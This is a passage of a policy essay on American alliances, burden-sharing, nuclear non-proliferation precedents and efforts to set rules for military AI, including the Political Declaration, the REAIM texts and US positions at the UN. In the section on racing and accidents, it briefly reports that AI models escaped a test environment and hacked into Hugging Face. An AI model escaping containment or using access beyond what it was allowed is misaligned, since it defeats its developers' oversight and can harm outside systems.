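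Spain's argument is weaker on future needs. Rutte said in 2025 that NATO was convinced Spain would have to spend 3.5 per cent to meet its capability targets. On the day of the Ankara summit, Trump threatened to end all trade with Spain, as ntv's *Trump will allen US-Handel mit Spanien einstellen* (2026) reported. Sánchez answered that the European Union negotiates trade for all its members.

Allies in Asia contribute in ways that defense spending as a share of GDP does not measure. Japan hosts more American military personnel than any other country, half of them on Okinawa, about 400 miles from Taiwan, according to *Legacy or Liability?* (Chivvis, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment audit of seven US alliances. Australia has opened its bases to American marines and bombers, and under AUKUS it has agreed to put about $3 billion into American submarine yards. South Korea also hosts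 large American forces, but it keeps its army focused on North Korea and has been reluctant to help against China. It can reasonably argue that its army deters a war the United States would otherwise have to help fight.

Ukraine has no American security guarantee. In 1994 it agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory for assurances that obliged nobody to defend it. Its government argues that its soldiers now protect the rest of Europe by wearing down the Russian army. NATO's leaders accepted part of this argument in *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026), which says that Ukraine "contributes to transatlantic security" and pledges €70 billion in military aid for 2026. European allies and Canada finance most of that aid. Some of the money goes to American manufacturers because, as Rutte told ministers in NATO's *Opening remarks at the meeting of the North Atlantic Council*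 (2026), only the United States can deliver crucial air defences.

China and Russia see American alliances as a threat. In December 2021 Russia demanded that NATO stop enlarging and withdraw forces from countries that had joined since 1997. Its best argument is that it has to plan around what NATO forces near its border could do, whatever their governments intend. China made a similar objection when South Korea agreed in 2016 to host an American missile-defence battery. Chinese officials feared that the battery's radar could see into China and weaken the country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Jervis's security dilemma gives both complaints some support.

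Russia's conduct has undercut its case against NATO enlargement. It invaded Ukraine, which was not in NATO and was not close to joining. Finland's entry in 2023 roughly doubled NATO's land border with Russia, yet Russia kept moving troops from that area to Ukraine. China's military expansion has also given its neighbours a reason to want American help.

Many non-aligned states object that great-power rivalry harms them even though they have no security guarantee. A nuclear war fought to protect Germany or Japan could cause famine in countries that had no say in it. The war with Iran disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, on which many poorer countries depend for fuel. The US can reply that its navy helps keep open the sea routes these states use for trade, and that they pay nothing for this protection. Both points can be true, because the US Navy can protect trade in peacetime and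 also take part in a war that interrupts it.

### Gains that defence budgets leave out

Protecting allies brings the United States benefits that NATO's tables omit. Allied bases let its forces operate close to Russia and China, and allies buy American weapons partly so that their armies can fight alongside US forces. Allies also help with policies that Washington cannot carry out alone. Japan and the Netherlands, for example, have joined the United States in restricting exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to China. American controls alone would have left a large gap, because Japanese and Dutch companies make machines that American suppliers cannot fully replace.

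The protected states gain intelligence and technology as well as deterrence. Britain has privileged access to the F-35 fighter programme and works with the United States on nuclear weapons, submarines and military AI. Deterrence is the largest benefit and the hardest to measure, because nobody can count the attacks it has prevented. The drawbacks are uncertain too, because either side could be drawn into the other's war.

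Chivvis and colleagues tried to compare these benefits systematically, but only for American policy towards China. They took eight aims from the strategies and policy statements of three administrations:

- keeping advanced technology from China;
- limiting investment that would strengthen its military;
- finding other sources of chips;
- finding other sources of critical minerals;
- supporting deterrence in the Indo-Pacific;
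- producing weapons together;
- working together in international institutions;
- gaining influence in developing countries.

For each aim, they rated an ally's capacity and willingness to help as very important, somewhat important or not important. They then considered the risk that the ally would draw the United States into a war.

| Ally | Main contribution | Main limit or risk |
|---|---|---|
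| Japan | Helps with all eight aims; very important for seven | Low risk of drawing the US into a war |
| Australia | Bases, strike weapons and critical minerals | Willingness to cooperate has grown but is not steady |
| South Korea | Chips, minerals and shipyards | Reluctant to confront China; war with North Korea could involve China |
| France, Germany and the UK | Technology and diplomatic influence | Modest military role in the Indo-Pacific |
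| Philippines | Location near Taiwan | Limited forces; disputes in the South China Sea could escalate |

The authors concluded that the alliances remain a source of American strength but that Washington should be more careful about deepening them. They warned that allied leaders will stop supporting Washington's aims if it keeps undermining allies' trust, for instance through broad tariffs.

The study is more useful as a list of costs and benefits than as a comparison of them. Chivvis and colleagues did not convert costs and benefits into a common unit, so their ratings cannot show whether Japan's help is worth what the United States spends on defending it. They acknowledge that the ratings are subjective and that they excluded contributions unrelated to China, such as French help in defending Europe. They also left out the Netherlands, despite its importance to chip supply chains. The study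 appeared in October 2025, before the newest American strategies gave the Western Hemisphere a higher priority.

### Shared data, software and AI

AI is part of this bargain mainly through systems that allies share. At Ankara, NATO's leaders said they were developing a "transatlantic warfighting cloud" and "adopting powerful AI models". A military cloud lets forces from different countries store data and run software on connected networks, so a Polish unit could receive a target that an American drone had found. In 2025 NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir. The software grew out of the Pentagon's Project Maven and combines data from many sources to help commanders find targets and plan operations. Small allies gain the most from such systems, because few of them could collect the data or build the software alone.

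These services differ from deterrence because the provider can exclude an ally from them, even though serving another ally costs little once the software exists. Economists call such services club goods. The United States showed how exclusion might work in March 2025, when it suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week during a dispute over peace talks. An ally that relied on American cloud services for its daily operations could face similar pressure even if American troops stayed on its territory.

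European governments could reduce that risk by keeping data on their own servers and building alternatives, but they would have to pay for capabilities that the United States already has. Common systems could also complicate arms control. An ally that relies on American targeting software may find it hard to accept a rule that the United States rejects, unless it can switch off the prohibited functions or replace the system. Buying more drones and software does not by itself make a government less willing to limit them.

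## The view that American protection makes AI agreements possible

Some American officials and scholars think alliances make it easier for states to agree on rules for military AI. Their case rests on three premises:

1. A state under American protection needs fewer weapons of its own, so it gives up less by accepting a limit.
2. A country that protects many others can bring them together behind one text.
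3. Once dozens of governments accept a text, those outside the group have to explain why they will not meet the same standard.

If all three are true, steady American guarantees help multilateral rules, and doubts about the guarantees harm them.

The idea that a leading state can organise others long predates AI. In the 1970s the economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued that the Great Depression was so long and deep because Britain was no longer able to lead the world economy and the United States was unwilling to. Political scientists developed this into hegemonic stability theory, which holds that a dominant state will supply common rules because it gains enough from them to bear most of the cost. The large ally in Olson and Zeckhauser's model buys most of the defence for the same reason. In the 1980s Robert Keohane added that rules can outlast the dominance of the state that created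 them, because institutions are easier to maintain than to create.

Few supporters of this view apply the whole argument to AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, comes close. It calls American alliances a "proven asset" and wants the United States to lead its allies in setting global norms and standards for AI. In its survey of more than a dozen allies and partners, 80 per cent of officials said their country considered the United States a reliable partner on AI, though the survey took place years before the dispute over Greenland.

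Michael Horowitz led the Pentagon's 2023 revision of its policy on autonomous weapons. After the A Coruña summit, he and Kahn argued in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that governments find it hard to sign statements of principle when they are unsure of their relationship with Washington.

### How American allies gave up the bomb

The main precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. It recognises five nuclear powers. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and lets inspectors check its nuclear material. West Germany signed in 1969 and Japan in 1970, and South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975. All three were under American protection, and each had reason to fear a nuclear-armed neighbour.

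American protection often failed to remove the wish for nuclear weapons, so it may not explain why these countries did without them. During the Cold War, 12 of 27 states under American protection explored or pursued nuclear weapons, according to figures that Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, takes from a study of West Germany by Gene Gerzhoy. Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, counts five of 14 NATO allies as having at least considered the bomb by the 1970s, compared with one of the seven members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance.

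*Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (Gerzhoy, 2015) uses West German policy between 1954 and 1969 to explain how a protector can stop an ally from building nuclear weapons. An ally in a dangerous region can never be certain that its protector will still be there in 20 years, so it wants both the protector's guarantee and a bomb of its own. To prevent this, the protector has to threaten to withdraw its forces and also promise to keep them there if the ally gives up its nuclear programme. The threat works best on an ally that depends heavily on those forces.

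West Germany's history makes it hard to argue that reassurance is enough. The government still wanted its own nuclear weapons even though the United States had stationed hundreds of thousands of troops there, along with nuclear weapons to which West German soldiers had physical access. It backed away under American pressure, but its interest revived when President Lyndon Johnson dropped the Multilateral Force, a plan for NATO members to control some nuclear weapons jointly. Miller finds the history convincing but points out that it does not show how many troops, or how much consultation, an ally needs before it feels safe.

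Lanoszka argues that if an ally seeks nuclear weapons because it fears abandonment, threatening to abandon it should make it want them more. He thinks that economic and technological pressure works better, and that allies judge a security guarantee mainly by the protector's conventional troops on their soil. In his view, Washington can more easily prevent an ally from becoming interested in nuclear weapons than end that interest once it exists.

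South Korea's behaviour fits that account fairly well. Between 1974 and 1976 the United States pushed Seoul into ratifying the treaty and apparently shut down its weapons programme. Jimmy Carter then became president after promising to withdraw American ground troops from the country. In mid-1977 a South Korean nuclear scientist suggested to the American ambassador that Washington give Seoul the same nuclear umbrella as Japan. The ambassador was baffled, because South Korea already had both that promise and American nuclear weapons on its territory. Carter eventually abandoned the withdrawal, but South Korea kept breaching the inspection rules into the early 1980s.

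The United States put less pressure on Japan. Lanoszka writes that the Ford administration could have pressed harder for a clear Japanese pledge, and suggests it held back for diplomatic and possibly economic reasons. Japan renounced nuclear weapons but kept the ability to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel, the two routes to material for a bomb.

These cases support a narrower claim than the first premise. Protection gave the United States something to bargain with, but it did not persuade allies that they had no use for nuclear weapons. The bargaining worked when Washington clearly wanted restraint and the ally believed that restraint would keep American troops in place.

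### Where the nuclear comparison fails

A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Few plants can produce either, and inspectors can weigh and seal the material, then check later whether any is missing. A targeting program is software, so inspectors have no material to measure and an army can copy it in seconds. War on the Rocks also describes governments as reluctant to ban useful applications of AI and unwilling to be open about sensitive ones. Advanced chips are a partial exception, since they are physical objects that only a handful of companies can make. But export controls on the chips that train large models would do little to stop a drone from recognising a tank, which takes far less computing power.

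An American security guarantee is also less able to replace an ally's own military AI than its own nuclear weapons. A missile in Montana can help deter an attack on Germany, but software that warns a German unit of approaching drones has to run in that unit. A protected state may be able to forgo some autonomous weapons, but it can hardly leave all military AI to the United States.

Washington also wanted its allies to have no nuclear weapons in the 1960s, whereas it now wants them to use military AI, preferably American. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a research paper for UNIDIR, notes that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 includes getting allies to "use American AI". Washington might therefore use the leverage that kept West Germany from building a bomb to persuade an ally to adopt common rules for using military AI,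 but it is unlikely to persuade the ally to forgo the technology.

The Soviet Union also sponsored the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1967 it and the United States presented identical drafts, and each then pressed its allies to join. American protection helps explain why West Germany signed, but it cannot explain why almost every country eventually joined.

### The Political Declaration of 2023

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is the clearest attempt to build AI rules around American leadership. The State Department released it on 16 February 2023, the last day of the first REAIM summit in The Hague. The release probably surprised the organisers, according to the European Leadership Network. Bonnie Jenkins, the department's senior arms control official, invited "all states to join us in implementing international norms", Reuters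 reported in *US issues declaration on responsible use of AI in the military* (2023).

No other government publicly joined at first. Depp (2023), in *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral*, warned that the text could "die on the vine" and advised Washington to begin with NATO, Australia and Japan. American diplomats spent the next nine months negotiating changes, most of them to single words. The largest was the removal of a clause on keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, explains that many of the states involved did not want to appear to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing how to limit them. (Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed a similar principle between themselves in November 2024.)

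The revised text appeared in November 2023 and contains ten measures. Steene and Jenks (2023) comment on each one in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Steene, a Pentagon official, helped develop the declaration, so the commentary is a good guide to what the United States thought it was asking for.

| Subject | What states should do | What the text leaves to them |
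|---|---|---|
| Law | Take steps, such as legal reviews, to keep military AI within international law | Each state answers only for the obligations it already has |
| Oversight | Have senior officials oversee systems whose use has serious consequences | Which systems those are |
| Bias | Take "proactive steps" to minimise unintended bias | They may build in bias deliberately, for example to promote more soldiers with language skills |
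| Records | Make data, methods and design transparent and open to audit | Only a state's own defence staff need to see them |
| Training | Teach users what a system can't do, so that they do not trust it too readily | How much training is sufficient |
| Testing | Test systems rigorously throughout their lives | How rigorously, depending on the harm a failure could cause |
| Safeguards | Be able to detect unintended behaviour and, for example, switch a system off | Which safeguards are appropriate |

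Under the remaining measures, states should adopt the principles within their armed forces, ensure that relevant staff take appropriate care, and give each system a well-defined use. Endorsers also agree to publish "appropriate information" about what they have done. The declaration doesn't ban anything, and it covers everything from weapons to payroll software.

Several of the declaration's measures repeat what the Pentagon already required of itself. Under its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, senior officials must approve most such weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them. In DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new ‘responsible AI’ declaration* (2024), Horowitz called this "a huge bureaucratic lift". The declaration could therefore mean real work for a country with no comparable procedure, even though it asked the United States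 to change little.

The number of endorsers grew quickly after the revision. The U.S. State Department (2023) listed 45 besides the United States in mid-November 2023. By January 2024 the total, including the United States, had reached 51. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025) put the total at 58 at the end of 2024.

The endorsers held their first full meeting at the University of Maryland on 19 and 20 March 2024. CISSM's *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI*, an account by the centre that co-hosted it, counts 161 representatives from 60 countries, 14 of which attended only as observers. South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands described how they were putting the principles into practice, and the Pentagon demonstrated an online toolkit for checking AI projects. The meeting also set up three working groups, which Breaking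 Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) describes:

- the United States and Bahrain led work on testing and technical safeguards;
- Canada and Portugal took training and accountability;
- Austria took legal review and oversight by senior officials.

Austria's role matters because it is neutral and sponsors the UN resolutions on autonomous weapons. It evidently saw no contradiction between the American declaration and its own campaign for a binding treaty.

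### The REAIM texts of 2023 and 2024

The Netherlands and South Korea had meanwhile gathered about as many states without American leadership. At the 2023 summit, 57 states endorsed the REAIM Call to Action, committing to use military AI in line with their legal obligations and without undermining international security. The text was cautious about human control, calling for human oversight of AI systems while "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities", Courthouse News reported.

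The Seoul summit in September 2024 went further, with a Blueprint for Action that lists 20 actions. As well as weapons, it covers cyber operations, electronic warfare, information operations and software that helps commanders plan operations. It states that humans remain responsible for what the systems do, and that staff should be able to understand and trace the systems' outputs. Palayer and Bruun report that 63 states adopted it. China, India and Israel attended but did not adopt it, and the organisers had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

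These two texts are evidence against the premise that a protector must be the one to bring governments together. When the United States presented its own draft in The Hague, no other government backed it, while two smaller countries at the same meeting won support for the Call to Action from dozens of governments, including both leading AI powers. Depp replied in 2023 that the Call to Action was easier to sign because it was much narrower in scope.

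A defender of American leadership could add that the Netherlands and South Korea are both American allies, and that perhaps they felt safe promoting restraint because the United States helped to defend them. That is plausible, but it changes the argument, because American protection would then be giving allies the confidence to lead rather than giving Washington the power to lead.

### A coalition mostly of allies

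By mid-November 2023, 45 states had joined the Political Declaration. Just over two-thirds of them, 31, were allies, counting 28 NATO members and Australia, Japan and South Korea. China and Russia had not joined, nor had India, Israel and Pakistan, which also have nuclear weapons.

Horowitz said in January 2024 that the endorsers were "not just the usual suspects", and he had a point. The other 14 included Singapore, Morocco, Malawi, Liberia and Libya, none of which has an American security guarantee. Allies did not join automatically. Neither Norway, a founding member of NATO, nor the Philippines had endorsed the text by March 2024. Depp wanted Washington to concentrate on both, partly for the sake of military cooperation. The United States hoped to base autonomous systems in countries such as the Philippines, and a government that considered those systems unsafe might refuse to work with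 them.

The membership is a more serious problem for the premise that a large coalition puts pressure on outsiders. In 2024 Depp conceded that talking only to those who already agree "does little to change behavior", and that a norm has to win over undecided states before it constrains anyone. There is little sign that the declaration won over the states that mattered most. China refused to join the Blueprint when the American coalition was already in place. A text so closely associated with Washington may have made military AI rules look like a tool of the American side.

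The United States won broader support for AI agreements when the subject was not military. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted a US-led resolution on safe and trustworthy AI without a vote, so neither China nor Russia blocked it. A senior official told reporters that the United States had made "a purposeful choice" to leave out military uses so that every country could agree.

### How much the declaration asked

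The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) judged the text too weak a response to autonomous weapons, and members of Stop Killer Robots said it fell far short of the framework that most states in the UN discussions wanted. By contrast, Charles Dunlap, a retired general and former senior Air Force lawyer, thought it too strict. He warned the United States against accepting restrictions that international law does not require and that could "hobble" its commanders.

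Depp answered Dunlap by arguing that a weapon with unintended bias or unpredictable behaviour is of no use to an army anyway. This is reasonable, but it supports the other critics. If the declaration mostly describes what a competent army would do for its own benefit, then states give up little by signing it, and a long list of signatures is weak evidence of whether American protection makes them willing to give anything up. The premise that protected states can accept limits more easily has never really been tested in this forum, because the declaration contains no limit that an ally would need protection to accept.

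Supporters make a better case when they present the declaration as a beginning, though that case depends on governments continuing the work. Depp thought voluntary norms could become the blueprint for a treaty and could keep up with the technology while treaty talks stalled. Steene and Jenks likewise call the declaration "only a first step". Common procedures for testing and legal review would make a later treaty easier to carry out, whoever negotiated it.

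### After the change of administration

The endorsers planned to reconvene in 2025, the year Trump returned to office. The declaration has no expiry date, and the UN secretary-general's report on military AI still listed it among current initiatives in June 2025. But by February 2026, just after the United States declined to endorse the text from the REAIM summit in A Coruña, Horowitz and Kahn were describing the declaration's training and exchange of expertise as work "previously done". They proposed that the REAIM summits take over some of it.

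The United States also changed its position at the UN, voting for the General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024 and against the next one in 2025. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, think the new administration is probably part of the reason. Grantland and colleagues describe a wider move away from multilateral leadership, and cite the complaint in the AI Action Plan that too many international efforts promote "burdensome" regulation.

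Supporters can reply that this confirms their view, since they always said that guarantees had to be steady, and cooperation weakened once American leadership became unreliable. Fewer states endorsed the A Coruña text than endorsed either of its predecessors, as supporters would expect. But American leaders were withdrawing from AI diplomacy while also casting doubt on their alliances, so the drop in support does not show which mattered more.

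Even if the explanation is right, it makes the strategy look fragile, because any American election can remove the condition the strategy depends on. The nuclear precedent was sturdier. Carter's plan to withdraw troops alarmed South Korea in 1977, but by then Seoul had ratified a treaty whose inspections did not depend on who was president. The Political Declaration, by contrast, created no inspectors or permanent staff, and much of its practical work depended on the State Department and the Pentagon.

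## The view that American advantage in AI comes first

On 6 November 2025 the United States and four other states voted in the UN's First Committee against a Dutch and South Korean resolution on military AI, though the United States had supported a similar text a year earlier. Its *Explanation of vote* said the Trump administration would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". The delegation feared "centralized control" over a critical technology and over American forces. It argued that settling the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. It also saw no need for outside rules, since the Pentagon had been the first military to issue a policy on autonomous weapons (in 2012) and to adopt ethical principles for AI (in 2020). The United States called itself the "gold standard" and welcomed talks with other countries outside the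 UN.

The resolution was far more modest than that. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that it urged states to address the opportunities and risks of military AI and arranged a three-day meeting in 2026 to exchange views. According to a United Nations transcript, the resolution's sponsors told the committee that some states were ready to move quickly while others were still working out national policies.

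American officials were objecting to where such talks might lead, and their concern has a precedent. The Arms Trade Treaty began with a 2006 UN General Assembly resolution that mainly asked governments for their views, and only the United States voted against it. The Assembly adopted the treaty seven years later, but the United States never ratified it and so has no duty to follow it.

The offer to talk outside the UN has produced little so far. Three months after the vote, the United States declined to endorse even the voluntary principles from the non-UN summit in A Coruña.

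The administration does not oppose arms control in general. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), prepared ten days before the vote, predicts that AI will increase confidence in arms control agreements and calls "persistent non-compliance by certain states" unacceptable. That complaint is central to the case for putting American advantage first.

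### Why this is not isolationism

The White House set out its wider policy in July 2025 in *America's AI Action Plan*. The plan's premise is that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards" and gain economic and military benefits, a passage reproduced in *Noteworthy* (2025), an annotated edition by the Washington think tank CNAS. Under the plan, the United States should therefore spread American models, chips and standards abroad and turn its lead into "an enduring global alliance", while stopping adversaries from "free-riding" on its investment. Digital Policy Alert's *White House adopted the Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) lists tighter export controls on advanced chips, including better verification of their location, and new controls on chipmaking equipment.

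The administration wants allies to buy American AI, help supply the chip industry and take on more of their own defence, whereas an isolationist would want fewer ties abroad and care little about whose software a foreign ministry uses. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said he wanted to ensure that "the world continues to run on American technology", SpaceDaily reported. Export controls also depend on other governments. In November 2026 the United States moved to restrict several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). Such limits are hard to enforce without help from the countries that host the data centres.

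Under this policy, allies get access to American technology but no vote on how the United States uses it. Some outside supporters of American leadership would offer them more. The Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026) argues that "American strength scales with allies". It recommends an "allied AI stack" (chips, cloud services and models that work together across friendly countries), shared institutions, and help for partners to govern AI themselves. The report comes from a commission with members from Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among other companies, several of which would profit from selling such a stack.

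### What Trump said in autumn 2026

On 13 September 2026, the day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down, reporters asked Trump whether he agreed. Trump said "We can put guardrails," but he blamed the warnings on "negative forces" and added that "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He then called the threat to human survival a "hoax" in a social media post (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*).

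Trump took the same position at the General Assembly on 22 September. He said that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and also that "we have to be careful" (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*). According to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), he said the Justice Department would watch the technology closely.

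By November Trump sounded more open to domestic rules. He told CBS "I don't mind guardrails," provided they did not leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, and said he was open to working with Democrats on them. According to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026), he had previously preferred to let technology companies police themselves. He also said that China had no such restrictions, but China has required security assessments of many public chatbots since 2023. Those rules do not limit its armed forces.

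Trump still opposed international rules. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but then opposed regulating it. Reports differ on what kind of regulation he opposed. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on White House pool reports, says he opposed any form of "robust regulation", while Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) says he opposed "globalist regulation". The first version would also cover strict American laws, which would be hard to reconcile with his remarks to CBS, while the second would not. In both versions, he rejected the kind of international oversight that other governments had proposed.

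### Why rules might bind only the honest

The reasoning behind this policy has four steps:

1. The country that leads in AI will have the stronger armed forces.
2. Open societies tend to keep their promises, because journalists, courts and legislators can expose a breach. A closed government can break its promises in secret.
3. Inspectors cannot reliably tell whether an army is obeying a limit on its software.
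4. A treaty would therefore hold back the United States and leave a dishonest rival free.

The Biological Weapons Convention is the best historical example. President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and the Soviet Union signed the convention, which had no inspections, in 1972. Moscow secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people, and Russia admitted this only in 1992.

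Similar reasoning had support in Washington before Trump returned to office. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an independent body created by Congress and chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons because it thought that nobody could verify a ban and that Russia and China would probably not keep their promises. But it wanted Washington to seek commitments from both countries that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

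Jervis's game helps to show how much cheating a treaty can tolerate. Take an honest state that always keeps its word. Let CC, DD and CD now stand for what mutual restraint, an unrestricted race and being secretly cheated are worth to it. If q is the chance that the rival cheats, the treaty is better than the race when

(1 − q) × CC + q × CD > DD, or q < (CC − DD) / (CC − CD).

As an invented example, suppose that mutual restraint is worth 3 to a state, a race is worth 1, and keeping to the treaty while the other side secretly cheats is worth 0. The treaty is then worth having as long as the chance of cheating is below two-thirds. If the other side's cheating could make the honest state lose a war, and that outcome is worth −17 instead of 0, the chance must be below 10 per cent. Supporters insist on both the first step and the third because a state can tolerate weak verification or high stakes,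 but not the two together.

The second step is weaker than the Soviet biological programme suggests. In the 1970s, the same closed government that cheated on the biological weapons treaty largely kept to agreed limits on missile launchers, which American satellites could count. The chance of being caught may therefore matter more than the type of government.

Verification is also more practical for some kinds of AI than for others. The Action Plan's proposed methods for locating exported chips might help inspectors check a limit on training large models, but not a limit on targeting software. Trump himself told the General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would develop an AI system to verify the Biological Weapons Convention. That treaty is the best example of cheating that went undetected, and if AI can help police it, governments can work on the problem of weak verification.

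Early detection would also limit the damage from a violation. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile banned by a 1987 treaty, and in 2019 it left the treaty. Russia had a head start of several years by then, but leaving freed the United States to respond. Violations involving targeting software would be harder to detect, because an army can test it indoors.

### How long an American lead would last

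A country that refuses limits while it is ahead may regret it once others catch up. In 1970 the United States began to deploy missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a different target. It did not give them up in the 1972 arms agreement with Moscow, partly because it led in the technology. Within a few years the Soviet Union deployed its own, which were larger and could carry more warheads, and American planners began to fear that their land-based missiles might not survive an attack. Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated the agreement, later said he wished he had thought through the consequences.

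AI may spread even faster, since rivals can steal a model or learn from published research. The Atlantic Council, which wants the United States to stay ahead, concedes that competitors are "closing capability gaps faster than anticipated". A lead in models also does not guarantee a lead on the battlefield. China makes most of the world's small commercial drones, and an army with a better model may still run short of drones to use it in.

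If leads are short, secret cheating also does less lasting harm. In the example, raising CD from −17 to −5 increases the tolerable chance of cheating from 10 to 25 per cent.

Supporters of the American lead have two good answers. Advanced chips are harder to copy than software, and because AI now helps to develop its successors, a lead of a few months could grow. Both are reasons to take the race seriously, but neither shows how large a lead would have to be to decide a war.

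### Whether racing causes accidents

Competition gives developers a reason to test less. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Roytburg reports that Anthropic and Google also disclosed incidents. She also notes that Amodei asked that independent evaluators have complete access to leading AI companies, and that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed his call to slow down. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, thought the fears were overblown.

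These failures occurred in companies' tests, and armies can keep their systems on closed networks. But automated weapons have already killed friendly forces in war. In 2003 American Patriot batteries, which could identify and engage targets with little human input, shot down a British and an American aircraft in Iraq, killing three aircrew.

Suppose the risk of accidents lowers the value of an unrestricted race in the worked example from 1 to −3. If CD is still −17, the honest state can accept a 30 per cent chance of cheating. A government that worries about accidents with its own AI should therefore accept a higher risk of cheating than a government that worries only about its rival.

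Trump answered that winning would help to address the risks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a fuller version of this case in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, arguing that a country can pause for safety work only if it is well ahead of its rivals. That is plausible, but it requires the leader to give up part of its lead for the sake of caution. Trump told the UN that he was "not going to stifle growth", which gives other countries little reason to expect that he would do so.

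### Whether others will write the rules

The General Assembly approved the members of its scientific panel on AI over strong American objections, as Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* reports. In November 2026 the Second Committee passed a Russian draft on AI governance that Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) quotes Dmitry Chumakov, a Russian diplomat at the UN, as saying that the draft's supporters wanted a digital future that certain countries and corporations do not dictate. The draft leaves out military AI and would affirm the UN's role in discussing other uses, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

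The Russian draft is weak evidence that American absence was to blame, because the United States was present, objected alongside the European Union, and lost. The Dutch and South Korean resolution is better evidence, because its sponsors are American allies and had consulted Washington on the text. A delegation that rejects any UN role has little to offer in exchange for changes to the wording.

Defenders of the policy can reply that Assembly resolutions are only recommendations, and that governments follow the standards built into the products they use. A ministry that runs on American cloud services has to work with American technical choices whatever the UN decides. Yet the administration evidently thinks some of these texts matter, since the Action Plan also directs American officials to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies, which they can do only by taking part.

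### Whether American policy is enough

The "gold standard" consists largely of rules that the Pentagon can rewrite. Its directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a human to approve each attack. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review of a new weapon when the military need is urgent. The Pentagon's ethical principles are also department policy, and no treaty or statute requires it to keep them.

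Presidents can reverse civilian AI policy just as easily. Trump revoked several of Biden's AI directives by executive order in January 2025, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan* notes that his own Action Plan has no independent legal force. China therefore has little reason to disarm in response to an American directive, and allies cannot count on one when planning for the next decade.

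Treaties are not permanent either. The United States left the 1987 missile treaty on six months' notice. American forces also remain bound by the laws of war whatever happens to the directive, and the Pentagon can tighten its own rules far faster than 128 states can amend a convention. But a treaty's notice period gives other governments time to prepare, which a directive does not. Congress has required the Pentagon to report changes to the directive within 30 days, but this does not prevent the changes. Congress could also write the directive's main requirements into law. That would keep the decision in American hands, as the administration wants, and make the requirements much harder for a single official to undo.

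## The view that Washington and Beijing must agree first

A law passed by Congress would bind only American forces. Some scholars and former officials therefore want the United States and China to agree on limits before bringing in other countries. Henry Kissinger and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison made the best-known case for this in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023). They regarded the two countries as the only AI superpowers and urged their leaders to begin with direct talks.

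If either the United States or China rejects a limit, many of the most capable systems remain unrestricted, and every other country has a reason to refuse it too. Two governments can also trade concessions more easily than the 128 members of the CCW, any of which can block a decision.

The argument applies better to large AI models than to weapons. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it could identify, and China about 15 per cent. Drones are far more widespread. Russia, Ukraine, Turkey, Israel and Iran all build them, and a deal between Washington and Beijing would not bind those countries.

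### What happened in the Cold War

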